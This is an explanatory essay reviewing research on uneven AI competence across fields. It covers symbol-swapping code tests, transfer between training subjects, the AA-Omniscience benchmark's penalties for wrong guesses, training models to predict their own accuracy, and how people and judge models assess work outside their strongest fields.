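A cleaner test changes only the notation. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked models to work out the final values of variables in programs written in a simplified C. The prompt included a full set of rules defining each symbol. In one version, the usual symbols kept their usual meanings. In another, unfamiliar characters from the Caucasian Albanian script replaced them. In a third, familiar symbols swapped meanings, so that "+" meant subtract and "<" meant greater than. Most of the models almost always matched a rule to its plain English description, so they could read the rules.

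| Model | Programs | Usual symbols | New symbols | Swapped meanings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | Short, written by people | 100% | 84% | 41% |
| GPT-5-mini | Short, written by people | 99% | 94% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Short, written by people | 100% | 94% | 97% |
| GPT-5-mini | Long, machine-generated | 51% | 23% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Long, machine-generated | 69% | 49% | 26% |

The strongest model lost very little on short programs, but on long ones, with a median of about 800 lines, even Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 20 points with new symbols and 43 with swapped ones. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better.

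Part of the loss with new symbols could be an artefact of program length. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and they split the rare characters into more tokens, so the long programs became about twice as long. Swapping symbols' meanings adds no length, but it tests whether a model can override a habit rather than whether it can cope with something it has never seen. Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, used new symbols that each take up a single token. They also made the task easier by asking only whether a program would run or stop with an error, and which rule it broke. The open coding models they tested still did especially badly with both new and swapped symbols.

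Neighbouring subfields often share their mathematics but differ in notation. For example, particle physicists and specialists in gravity commonly use opposite sign conventions for distances in space and time. A model that has seen one convention far more often could slip back into it during a long calculation, much as a human specialist may see a familiar pattern that isn't there. None of these studies tested people on the swapped symbols, though people would surely make mistakes too.

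### Subjects where a computer can check the answer

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score each attempt. In mathematics and coding, a program can do this easily by comparing the final answer with the right one or by running the code. In *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) argues that this is why models have improved so much faster in those subjects than in law or sales. The concept in the title is the "sim-to-real gap", the difference between a training simulation and the real task. A robot can learn to walk in simulation because a floor doesn't react to it. It can't easily learn to hammer a nail that way, because a small error in the simulated friction leads it to learn a grip that fails with a real hammer. Models can learn coding in simulation because Python works the same way in training as it does at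 work. Most professional work involves other people, whom nobody can simulate well.

If Lee is right, models should be strong wherever a task has a definite answer, regardless of subject. This fits the earlier finding that accuracy depends more on the kind of task than on the field. It also raises the question of how much training in a subject with checkable answers improves performance in other subjects.

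In several experiments, researchers trained a model on one subject and tested it on others. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) and *When Domains Interact* (2026) include training on mathematics. *REASONING GYM* (2025) trained a model on games, among other tasks.

| Experiment | Trained on | Tested on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Can One Domain Help Others?* | Mathematics | Puzzles | 9.1% to 24.1% |
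| *Can One Domain Help Others?* | Mathematics | Coding | Got worse |
| *When Domains Interact* | Mathematics | Graduate science (GPQA) | 10.7% to 19.6% |
| *When Domains Interact* | Mathematics | Logic | 21.3% to 30.3% |
| *When Domains Interact* | Mathematics | Puzzles | 2.1% to 5.9% |
| *REASONING GYM* | Games | Algebra | Up 21.8% |

Most of the changes are gains, but it is less clear what the models learned. If the researchers kept GPQA's four options, both science scores are below what random guessing would score. The model may mostly have learned to finish its answers in the required format. *When Domains Interact* concludes that science improves partly through training on other subjects, while logic and puzzles mainly need training of their own. That is hard to reconcile with the large gain on puzzles in the other study, although the two studies used different puzzles and models. The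 decline in coding after training on mathematics is also odd, since both subjects have checkable answers and seem to require similar care.

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) tested separately how the subject of the training tasks and the scoring method affect what a model learns. Some models were scored by a program that checks answers, and others by a reward model, a second model that rates the quality of responses. Training on ordinary chat prompts with a reward model improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics with a checker. But open-ended writing needed a reward model to improve, and with a checker its gains levelled off whatever the prompts were about.

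If practice at chatting can improve a model's mathematics, then reinforcement learning must partly be bringing out knowledge that the model already had from pre-training. A subfield that the pre-training text barely covers would then gain little from practice in other fields. But the chat experiment, like at least two of the other three, used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Developers train leading models for much longer and on far more tasks, so practice in one field could affect other fields differently in those models.

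Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, offer a theory in which training on one skill can improve or worsen another. Each training step changes the model's parameters, and they measure how much of that change goes towards each skill. Because training is finite, effort spent on one skill usually leaves less for the rest, except when skills are coupled. They measure coupling by the cosine of the angle between the directions in which the parameters must move to improve each skill. A cosine near 1 means the same change improves both skills, while a negative cosine means that improving one makes the other worse. In the models above, mathematics might be positively coupled with puzzles and negatively coupled with coding. This is an interpretation after the fact, since Shu and Wei ran no experiments.

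### Skills that a model only partly learns

A model can have all the information it needs and still fail, as two models did when they misapplied the published black hole formulas. It is very hard to tell which step went wrong in a large model, so Tsiokos built a game in which every step is known (*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, 2026).

Each board in the game has four records, and each record adds a weight to one of five slots. The lower-level skill is adding up the weights in each slot. A board is low, neutral or high depending only on the total in its first slot, and the upper-level task is to predict which kind comes next. A high board switches a hidden mode on, a low board switches it off, and a neutral board leaves it unchanged. When the mode is on, the next board has a 50% chance of being high and a 25% chance of being low, and these chances are reversed when it is off. To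 predict well, a network must classify the current board correctly and keep track of the mode set by earlier boards.

Tsiokos trained small networks on the predictions alone, then looked for the slot totals inside them with a probe, a simple classifier for reading a quantity from a network's internal state. Training raised the share of boards on which the probe could read the first slot's total from 26–37% to 97–98%. For the other four slots, which don't affect the prediction, the share fell from 24–37% to 5–10%. When Tsiokos changed the task so that all five slots mattered, the probe could read all five on about 90% of boards. The networks seem to have learned the parts of addition that their task rewarded and little else. If large models learn in the same way, a model could be weak in a neighbouring subfield because that subfield depends on a part of a shared skill that training never rewarded.

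The networks' average error was about a thirtieth of the pass mark or less. But on sequences designed to test the mode, their worst predictions were off by about 0.25, measured as half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and true probabilities. The correct predictions for the two modes also differ by 0.25, so the worst errors were about as large as if the networks had used the wrong mode.

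In another set of networks, Tsiokos checked all 24,435 possible boards. Three training runs misread 473 boards between them, and 433 of these had first-slot totals close to a boundary between low, neutral and high. Only about 4% of all boards are that close. Further experiments changed one thing at a time:

- Some networks had also learned to report the totals, but their predictions did not use those reports. Connecting the two cut the number of misread boards by a factor of between 1.3 and 17.
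- Networks that received the exact totals as plain numbers misread 10 to 317 boards. With a separate input for each possible total, they misread no more than two.
- A network that added perfectly lost much of this ability after a single further training step on prediction alone. With the standard training method, between 5 and 518 of 1,555 test sums were still right.

In each of the first two comparisons, the networks learned from the same boards, so gaps in the training data can't explain their differences. Performance also depends on how a skill connects to the task that needs it and on whether later training damages the skill.

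This explains only part of the failures. Tsiokos examined 162 selected sequences and found 42 with errors above the limit. In 20 of these, the network had also misread the current board. In three others, it failed to carry the mode forward, and the remaining 19 are unexplained. The networks are also very small, with about 40,000 parameters, and there were only three runs of each kind, so the same proportions may not hold in a model millions of times larger.

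### How a good average can hide holes

The jaggedness model that Gans proposed, with its bridge of short and long spans, deals only with coverage, or how densely the AI's known points lie along the line of tasks. The right answer changes along the line by a random walk, so the answers to two tasks tend to differ more the further apart the tasks are. Between two known points, the AI's best estimate lies on a straight line between their answers. In a gap of length X, at a distance d from one end, the expected squared error is:

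error = d × (X − d) / X

The error peaks at X/4 in the middle, and its average across the gap is X/6.

On the bridge with spans of 2 and 8 metres, the average error is 0.33 on the short span, 1.33 on the long one, and 1.13 over the whole bridge. Suppose someone crossing it can tolerate an error of up to 1.2. Judging by the overall average, the AI is good enough, but the error is above 1.2 for about 5 metres in the middle of the long span, which is half of the crossing.

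If known points are scattered at random, with λ of them per unit of length, the average gap between them is 1/λ. But a random task is more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one, so the gap around it is, on average, twice that length. The expected error is therefore 1/(3λ), twice what it would be in a gap of average length. A benchmark can understate the error further if its questions come mostly from well-covered areas, because its average will leave out many of the gaps.

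In this basic version, no field is weaker than another, and holes occur by chance. A weak subfield requires the known points to be sparser in one stretch of the line, an extension that Gans mentions. A subfield with a quarter of the density would have roughly four times the expected error. The model also assumes that the AI makes the best possible use of what it knows. Tsiokos's networks didn't, so real AI models probably have some holes that more coverage would not fill.

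### Why models and people have different weak spots

Human experts are limited mainly by time, because the years they spend learning the patterns of one area are years they can't spend on another. A model's training covers chemistry, law and medieval history together, so its weak spots should appear where there is little training text, where no program can check the answers, or where the model never properly learned to apply an intermediate skill to the task. These weak spots need not follow the boundaries of human specialties.

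In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small language model to solve the 15 puzzle, a grid of numbered tiles that the player slides into order. The training set was a million solved puzzles, each from a random starting position. The model then solved 99.9% of new random puzzles, but it failed on a puzzle that was one move from the solution, and when the puzzle was already solved it kept moving tiles. People, who learn the easy positions first, would find this failure absurd. But only about one random puzzle in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so the model had probably never seen one that easy in training.

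Models and human experts working outside their fields probably share some weaknesses. A subfield with few specialists also produces few papers, so it may be hard for both. Both may also lack practical knowledge that specialists rarely write down, such as the knowledge that outsiders lacked when they designed a taste experiment. But people will often choose badly if they decide which work to give a model by asking what a human expert would find difficult.

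### What should happen as models get larger

If frequency is the main cause, larger models should improve everywhere but remain worse on rare facts than on common ones. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) cites earlier studies that found this pattern. Kandpal and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters to answer questions about rare facts competitively. They extrapolated from one family of models answering from memory, so their estimate is a poor guide to newer models that can search. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) combines model size and topic frequency in one formula for factual recall, which should eventually allow better forecasts.

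In Gans's model, adding known points never increases the expected error on any task, and the average error falls in proportion to their number, but the unevenness relative to that average stays the same. Shu and Wei expect something similar if developers enlarge a model but keep training it on a narrow set of goals. They think adding goals for neglected skills would even out the model's skills. Tsiokos makes no prediction about larger models and calls this "a test to run".

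Whether the available results show lasting unevenness depends on how we measure it. The gap in points between the best and worst research areas was much smaller for GPT-5.4 than for DeepSeek R1, so models seem to be becoming more even. But GPT-5.4 still made 1.4 times as many errors in its worst area as in its best, compared with 1.7 times for DeepSeek R1, so much of the unevenness remains in relative terms, roughly as Gans predicts. The two models also differ in much more than size, so we can't attribute the change to size alone.

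The programming experiments also conflict. Strong agents did almost as well in rare languages as in Python, which is unexpected under the frequency account. But when they had to write Brainfuck directly, most of the drop in performance returned. A larger model may therefore seem to have no weak subfields as long as it has tools and can turn an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one. The weakness could reappear where no such translation is possible or where the model can't test its answer.

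If checkable answers explain the gap between fields, it should persist or widen, because developers can keep adding practice in mathematics and coding more easily than in other work. Lee therefore doubts that AI will massively disrupt most other professions in 2027 or 2028. *Where and What to Reward?* counts against this prediction because it reports gains from reward models on tasks that no program could check. The extent of such gains in a specialist field depends on whether the reward model can distinguish good work from bad in that field.

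## Whether experts and models notice when they leave familiar ground

A drop in competence does less harm when the person or model flags it. Suppose a client asks each of two advisers 100 questions from an unfamiliar field. The first answers 30 correctly and declines the other 70. The second answers all 100 and gets 30 wrong, and the client can't tell which ones. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the second adviser is more useful, with a net score of 40 against 30. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm, the second adviser's score falls to −20, which is worse than asking nobody.

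The first adviser, who knows less than half as much, is the better choice once an error does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as a right answer does good. The second adviser's client could check all 100 answers, but that would use up most of the time the advice should save, while the first adviser's client knows exactly which 70 questions to take elsewhere.

If an error does k times as much harm as a right answer does good, acting on an answer does more good than harm on average only when the chance that it is right exceeds k / (1 + k). That threshold is 50% when k is 1, 75% when k is 3 and 99% when k is 99. To apply this rule, a client needs to know roughly how likely each answer is to be right, and an adviser who doesn't notice leaving familiar ground can't reliably provide that estimate.

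### Experts who judge other people's fields

In *Epistemic Trespassing*, the philosopher Ballantyne (2018) calls experts "trespassers" when they pass judgment in a field where they lack competence. Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace, trespassed when he insisted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. When medical researchers tested the idea and found no benefit, Pauling accused them of fraud and careless science.

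For Ballantyne, expertise consists of enough of a field's evidence and enough skill to interpret it, and a trespasser lacks one or both. He considers three defences a trespasser might offer:

- The other field has nothing relevant to add. Someone usually has to know a field fairly well to establish this.
- The trespasser's own evidence settles the question. That is hard to square with a debate that specialists are still having.
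- The trespasser's skills carry over. This needs a track record in the new field, which a newcomer doesn't have. If a classical pianist claims to play jazz like Oscar Peterson without having studied it, we should ask to hear some.

Ballantyne advises trespassers to lower their confidence, learn the other field or work with someone who knows it. But only people who realise they are trespassing can follow this advice, and *What's wrong with epistemic trespassing?* (2021) argues that a good account must also cover people who don't acknowledge that they are trespassing. Ballantyne explains their confidence using a 1999 argument by the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning that recognising a correct judgment takes the same knowledge as making one.

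We can't tell from cases like Pauling's how common the problem is. Experts who are confidently and publicly wrong attract attention, while those who quietly ask a colleague usually don't. The psychologists who kept to simpler experiments outside their specialty, for instance, may well have sensed that the work was unfamiliar.

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) helps explain why some professionals notice when they leave familiar ground and others don't. Daniel Kahneman had long studied flawed intuitions, and Gary Klein had long studied skilled ones in people such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree but mostly didn't. Both think professionals are usually skilled in only part of their work, a pattern they call "fractionated expertise". For example, auditors may be good with accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud, and weather forecasters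 predict temperature better than hail.

They argue that people develop reliable intuitions only if the environment is regular enough to learn and gives them the chance to learn it. A financial analyst may get prompt feedback on short-term judgments but only slow, ambiguous feedback on long-term ones. The analyst can then become confident in the long-term judgments too, without having any skill at making them. A faulty intuition feels the same as a sound one. Confidence often depends on how coherent the available information is, and flimsy information can be very coherent.

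Kahneman and Klein also describe professionals who do know their limits. Weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists typically resist requests for judgments outside their competence. A structural engineer, for example, will send a question about an unfamiliar material to someone who works with it. Kahneman and Klein associate this restraint with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes. The evidence is mainly Klein's impression of the people he had studied, without a count of how often they declined, but it suggests that whether people notice the limits of their field depends partly on their working conditions.

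### Claiming to know things that don't exist

In the 2015 paper *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, the psychologists Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning tested whether people claim to know about things that don't exist. In one experiment, 100 people rated how much they knew about personal finance in general and about 15 specific terms. The researchers had invented three of the terms, including "pre-rated stocks" and "annualized credit". People who thought they knew a lot about finance were more likely to claim knowledge of the invented terms, regardless of how much they actually knew.

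People who thought they knew a lot about biology, for example, were more likely to claim to know invented biology terms in particular, which a general habit of claiming to know everything wouldn't explain. The Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge* describes two further checks. In one, researchers warned 49 participants that some of the terms would be fake, but self-declared experts still claimed to know more of the fake terms, such as "meta-toxins". In the other, they randomly assigned people an easy quiz on famous American cities, a hard quiz on obscure places, or no quiz. Those who took the easy quiz rated their knowledge of geography higher and were then more likely to claim to know places that don't exist.

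The quiz is the best evidence that feeling knowledgeable causes the false claims, because people were randomly assigned to its versions. Even if a successful career has the same effect as an easy quiz, the biology result suggests that it wouldn't make experts overconfident everywhere, since people overclaimed only within the subject they thought they knew. The risk is probably greatest where experts regard a neighbouring subfield as part of their own, as a chemist might regard nutrition.

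In a follow-up, *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024) found that people who considered themselves experts were more likely to claim knowledge they didn't have, while true experts were less likely to.

*Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts* (Han and Dunning, 2024) compared how confident experts and non-experts were in their answers about climate science, psychological statistics and investment. The experts, tested in their own fields, were less overconfident overall and more confident when they were right. When they were wrong, however, they were at least as confident as the non-experts, so a client who listened for hesitation would catch no more of the experts' mistakes than of the non-experts'. None of these experiments followed the same professionals into another field to see whether their confidence fell along with their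 accuracy.

### How AA-Omniscience rewards admitting ignorance

Ordinary benchmarks give a model no reason to admit ignorance, because only an attempted answer can score a point. In November 2025, researchers at the testing company Artificial Analysis introduced *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark that penalizes wrong guesses (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). They asked 36 models 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. The models had no search tools and were told that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer.

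Another model sorts each response into one of four groups. One question asks for the heating value of a type of coke to one decimal place. The answer 24.8 is correct, 25 is partly correct and 28.0 is incorrect, while a response that expresses uncertainty and gives no figure counts as unanswered. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partly correct, incorrect and unanswered questions, the score is:

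index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

A second measure, the hallucination rate, is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model didn't get right:

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

At launch, GPT-5 with high reasoning effort had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. It got about 2,340 of the 6,000 questions right. Of the other 3,660, it gave wrong answers to 81%, or about 2,965. Its index was therefore 100 × (2,340 − 2,965) / 6,000, or about −10. The same arithmetic gives approximate counts for two other models.

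| Model at launch | Correct | Wrong | Partly correct or unanswered | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 2,160 | 1,872 | 1,968 | 4.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 960 | 1,310 | 3,730 | −5.8 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 2,340 | 2,965 | 695 | −10.4 |
| A model that declines everything | 0 | 0 | 6,000 | 0 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, answered fewer than half as many questions correctly as GPT-5 but scored higher on the index because it guessed much less. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth. The index subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, and the ranking depends on that choice. If the penalty were more than about 2.1 times as large, Haiku would overtake even Claude 4.1 Opus, but a model that declined every question would score higher than both.

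Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus came first in law, software engineering and the humanities and social sciences, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in business, and xAI's Grok 4 in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues conclude that users should choose a model for their own domain. This pattern sounds more like human specialisation than the correlations between benchmarks did. But the best overall score was only 4.8 and two other models scored above zero, so the leaders were close and small differences could change their order. GPT-5 also wrote the questions, which might favour models related to it.

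### Newer models know more but still guess

Scores have risen a lot since the benchmark's launch. The table uses figures from the launch and from two later Artificial Analysis leaderboards, the first when Claude Fable 5 led and the second when GPT-6 Astra led with an index of 44. The share of wrong answers is the accuracy minus the index. The last column is calculated from that share and may be off by a few points because of rounding.

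| Model | Accuracy | Index | Wrong answers, share of all questions | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 4.8 | 31% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 37 | 24% | 62% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65% | 43 | 22% | 63% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 43 | 24% | 73% |

The newer Claude models know far more, and this accounts for most of their improvement. When they don't know an answer, they give a wrong one more often than Claude 4.1 Opus did. Their self-knowledge may not have got worse, because the questions they still miss are different and probably harder, perhaps with more tempting wrong answers. But the results fit *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026), which argues that models have become more factual mostly by learning more facts and much less by getting better at telling what they know from what they don't.

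The newest leaderboard uses version 1.1 of the test, so its figures may not be strictly comparable with earlier ones. Artificial Analysis gives Claude Fable 5.2 the highest accuracy on the board, 79%. Even if all its other answers were wrong, its net score (the new name for the index) would be about 58. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have hallucination rates of 4%.

A rate that low could mean that a model recognises almost everything it doesn't know, or that it declines many questions, including some it could have answered. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had a rate of 1% on the two earlier leaderboards, and it presumably isn't exceptionally good at recognising what it doesn't know. The hallucination rate is only informative alongside accuracy.

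### Whether models abstain more where they know less

A model that noticed its weak fields would decline to answer more often in them. The launch results don't show whether models do this, because they compare domains by the combined index, and very different behaviour can produce the same index. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right in its best topic, answers 20 wrongly and declines 20, for an index of 40. If its index in another topic is 10, that drop alone doesn't show whether the model declined more questions there or answered more of them wrongly.

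| Topic | Right | Wrong | Declined | Index | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best topic | 60 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 50% |
| Weaker topic, if the model notices | 30 | 20 | 50 | 10 | 29% |
| Weaker topic, if it doesn't | 45 | 35 | 20 | 10 | 64% |

In the second row, the model answers far fewer questions correctly but declines to answer correspondingly more often, so a user sees no more errors than before. In the third row, it answers more questions correctly but gives 15 extra wrong answers without warning.

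The overall launch figures do show that models abstained too little. All but one attempted at least 65% of the questions, although none got more than 39% right. Larger models were more accurate but not consistently less prone to wrong answers, so knowing more didn't reliably make them more cautious.

Safety refusals complicate any comparison between fields. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI found Claude Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of questions on biology and cybersecurity. The developer had restricted biology because of what the model could do, so counting these refusals as abstentions could make the model seem to be recognizing the limits of its knowledge. Artificial Analysis instead counted the answers of Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model that took over when Fable 5's safeguards were triggered. This happened on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science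 questions.

A model can be well calibrated overall without being less confident in the fields where it is less reliable. Suppose it gives 70% confidence to every answer, and is right 90% of the time in chemistry and 50% in law. On a test with equal numbers of questions from each, it is right 70% of the time and so perfectly calibrated, even though it is underconfident in chemistry and overconfident in law. Calibration has to hold within each field, because a single figure for a mixed benchmark can hide large errors in opposite directions.

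The client needs confidence to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, a property called discrimination (different from the discrimination of a test question). Researchers measure it by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 50% for a useless signal and 100% for a perfect one. Yona and colleagues report that in published studies of factual questions this figure is usually between 70% and 85%. They simulated a well-calibrated model at 71% that gets a quarter of its answers wrong. To cut its errors to 5% by abstaining, it would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers. At 85%, it would still have to withhold about 28%.

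Many of those studies used older models such as GPT-4, and newer models may be better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Yona and colleagues suggest that models should express their uncertainty instead of either answering flatly or not answering. A doctor who presents a guess as a guess keeps a patient's trust even if the guess is wrong. Expressing uncertainty would help with answers a model is unsure of, but not with wrong answers it is completely confident in.

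### Training models to predict their own accuracy

If models can't yet tell where they are weak, developers might train them to. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (September 2026), Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer trained ten small open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how likely they were to get it right. The questions covered academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic, and the researchers held some topics out of training for testing.

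Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation averaged 0.73 on the test topics. Yax and colleagues found that the models had learned two different things rather than one general skill of self-assessment.

One was to predict accuracy, and the other was to predict their own consistency, meaning how strongly they favour a single option, whether or not it is right. Consistency is 0 if a model gives every option the same probability and 1 if it puts all the probability on one. A model that gives 97% to one wrong option out of four, and 1% to each of the others, has a consistency of 0.88 and an accuracy of 0.01. If its confidence follows consistency, it will be highly confident in a wrong answer.

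When one model, Qwen3.5-9B, was trained and tested on medical questions, its confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with the consistency of its answers and 0.81 with their accuracy. When it was trained and tested on arithmetic, with test problems that closely resembled the training ones, those correlations were 0.84 and 0.99. But when the researchers tested arithmetic-trained models on medicine or academic subjects, the models' confidence again followed consistency more closely than accuracy.

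Yax and colleagues also measured how far each of 38,581 test questions was from the training questions, using the cosine between numerical summaries of their texts. The further away a question was, the more the models' confidence followed the consistency of their answers instead of their accuracy. The learned ability to detect when it is undecided therefore carries over when a model moves to new subjects, but the ability to tell which of its firm answers are wrong does not. For instance, a model that switches to the wrong sign convention halfway through a calculation may do so every time and therefore report no doubt.

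These models were small and answered without reasoning first, so larger models may learn more. The result closely resembles what Kahneman and Klein describe in people, whose confidence depends more on how well their information fits together than on how good it is. Neither people nor models can check their beliefs against the truth by introspection alone. A structural engineer gets years of feedback on where their beliefs are wrong, and in this experiment the models predicted their accuracy well only where they had received similar feedback.

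### Guessing what a model can do from what it has just done

When neither confidence nor abstention gives a reliable warning, users have to judge for themselves where a model is competent. They usually judge people's competence by generalising from what they have seen. For example, they infer that someone who can solve a multivariable calculus problem can also solve a single-variable one, because people learn single-variable calculus first.

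Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people apply this habit to models. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had done on a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these predictions across 79 tasks, ranging from law and chemistry to logic puzzles. Most random pairs of questions changed nobody's estimate, so the researchers increasingly chose pairs that seemed likely to. Wrong answers changed people's estimates more often than right ones. After a mistake in chemistry, for example, people were likely to revise their estimate for a question about metabolism.

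These inferences were often wrong. Llama 2 correctly tracked football players as they swapped positions, which raised people's expectations for a nearly identical puzzle, but it got that puzzle wrong. It also calculated an economic quantity correctly but failed at basic arithmetic.

A better model can lead to worse results. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, one model can do only arithmetic, and a second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees the first model's limits gives it only arithmetic problems, and every answer is right. If the same user assumes the second model can do all mathematics and gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of problem, it will get a third of them wrong.

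Vafa and colleagues report that this happened with real models when mistakes were heavily penalized. They scored how well people's expectations matched each model's answers, and increased the penalty for trusting a wrong answer. When users needed only 50% confidence before relying on a model, GPT-4 scored best of eight models, at 0.569. When they needed 99%, it scored worst, at 0.379, and the much weaker Alpaca scored best, at 0.392.

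That last difference is tiny, and it comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions and a statistical model of people's expectations, so I wouldn't put much weight on the ranking. The low scores are more informative. At the strictest setting, the score is roughly the average doubt people had about questions the model got wrong. A score of 0.379 means they would have given GPT-4 about a 62% chance of answering those questions correctly. The figure for Alpaca is about 61%, so people were no better at spotting the weaker model's failures.

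People seem to be better at predicting when other people will be right than when models will, but the evidence for this is limited because nearly all of the 19,000 predictions were about models. The comparison covered only high-school chemistry and one kind of logic puzzle. It used 585 pairs of questions, and 15 people supplied the human answers. Participants didn't know which answers came from people. When they were more confident that a person would be right, that person was right more often. This relationship was much less clear for models. In MIT's *Large language models don’t behave like people* (2024), Rambachan says that models "don't actually show patterns of expertise like people would". The article also suggests that people may get better at these predictions as they get used to models. Both users and models have had more than two years to change since it was published.

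Models that do well in one subject tend to do well in others, so success in a neighbouring task is evidence of a model's general level, but it is only weak evidence about any particular task. For example, one GPT-5 agent always succeeded on a third of a set of similar tasks, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If "mixed" means that it succeeded half the time, its overall success rate was 50%. A user who knows this and sees the agent succeed once on a task can expect it to succeed again on that task with a probability of 83%, but the probability for a different task from the set is still 50%.

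The habit can also make users too pessimistic. A user who saw the small sliding-puzzle model fail one move from the solution would have given up on it, as would be reasonable with a person, and never learned that it could solve nearly all the hard puzzles. As on Gans's bridge, where the person crossing can't see the supports, one safe step is little evidence that the next is safe. Ballantyne's test for the pianist is therefore even more necessary for a model, and it has to cover many tasks of the kind the user needs.

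## How well people and models judge work outside their strongest fields

A user who can't predict where a model will fail might ask a second model, or a specialist from a nearby field, to check its answers. This works only if checkers working outside their strongest fields lose less of their ability to judge work than of their ability to do it.

There is a good argument that the ability to judge work should decline more slowly outside one's strongest fields than the ability to do it. Finding two whole numbers that multiply to 8,633 takes a while by hand, but anyone can confirm that 89 × 97 works. A reader who could never have devised a proof may still be able to follow it line by line. The argument depends on most work being easier to check than to do, as in these examples.

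Unlike the multiplication, a legal opinion or a research plan doesn't contain everything needed to check it. Its worst flaw may be an omission, such as a statute the writer never mentions, that only someone who knows the field would notice. Kruger and Dunning's argument applies to such cases. A judge without knowledge of the field still has to give a verdict, and may rely on things it can assess in any field, such as structure and vocabulary. In that case, the ability to judge work would decline as sharply as the ability to do it, and good writing would hide the decline.

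Percentage scores can also make judging seem to hold up better outside a judge's best field than it does. Suppose a judge marks answers as right or wrong. It is correct 95% of the time on questions it could solve itself, and it guesses on the rest. In its best field it can solve 95% of the questions, so it marks about 93% of the answers correctly. In a weaker field it can solve 60% and marks 77% correctly. Its score for solving questions drops by 35 points, but its score for judging drops by only 16 because about half of its guesses are correct. Those guesses hide more than half of the loss in its ability to judge.

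### Reviewers near to a proposal and far from it

For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Kevin Boudreau and colleagues ran a grant competition at a research university and randomly assigned evaluators to proposals at varying distances from their own expertise, producing 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. Because assignment was random, this can't be due to evaluators receiving weaker proposals in their own areas.

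Specialists may be harsher because they see more flaws, as the sensory psychologists did in Schraagen's experiment. But the grant competition compared scores with reviewers' distance from a proposal's field and had no independent measure of which proposals deserved the money, so the reviewers close to the field could also have been too strict.

In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), the economist Danielle Li studied the accuracy of peer review at the US National Institutes of Health. Reviewers were better informed about the quality of projects in their own area, but also more biased about them. The benefit of expertise slightly outweighed the harm from bias. Reviewers from other areas know less but are also less biased, so the quality of their decisions may fall less than their knowledge does.

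The two studies suggest that scientists are only modestly worse at reviewing other scientists' work outside their own field, at least within one broad area such as biomedicine. Neither study tested how well the same people do research in the distant field, so neither can show directly whether the ability to judge research or the ability to do it declines faster.

### Agreement with experts in industrial maintenance and German law

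A judge model grades or compares work by people or other models. Researchers usually test one by comparing its grades with experts' grades. The result means little on its own, because experts also disagree with one another, more in some fields than in others.

Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *PHMForge*, wrote 99 test problems about maintaining industrial equipment such as jet engines, bearings and batteries. Two experts rated 30 of the problems for realism, difficulty and the correctness of the official answer, and Claude Sonnet 4 rated the same 30 with the same instructions. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

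α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Between the two experts, alpha ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 on the three qualities and was 0.78 overall. With the model as judge, it was 0.61. So the experts had 22% of the disagreement expected by chance, while the comparison with the model had 39%, nearly twice as much.

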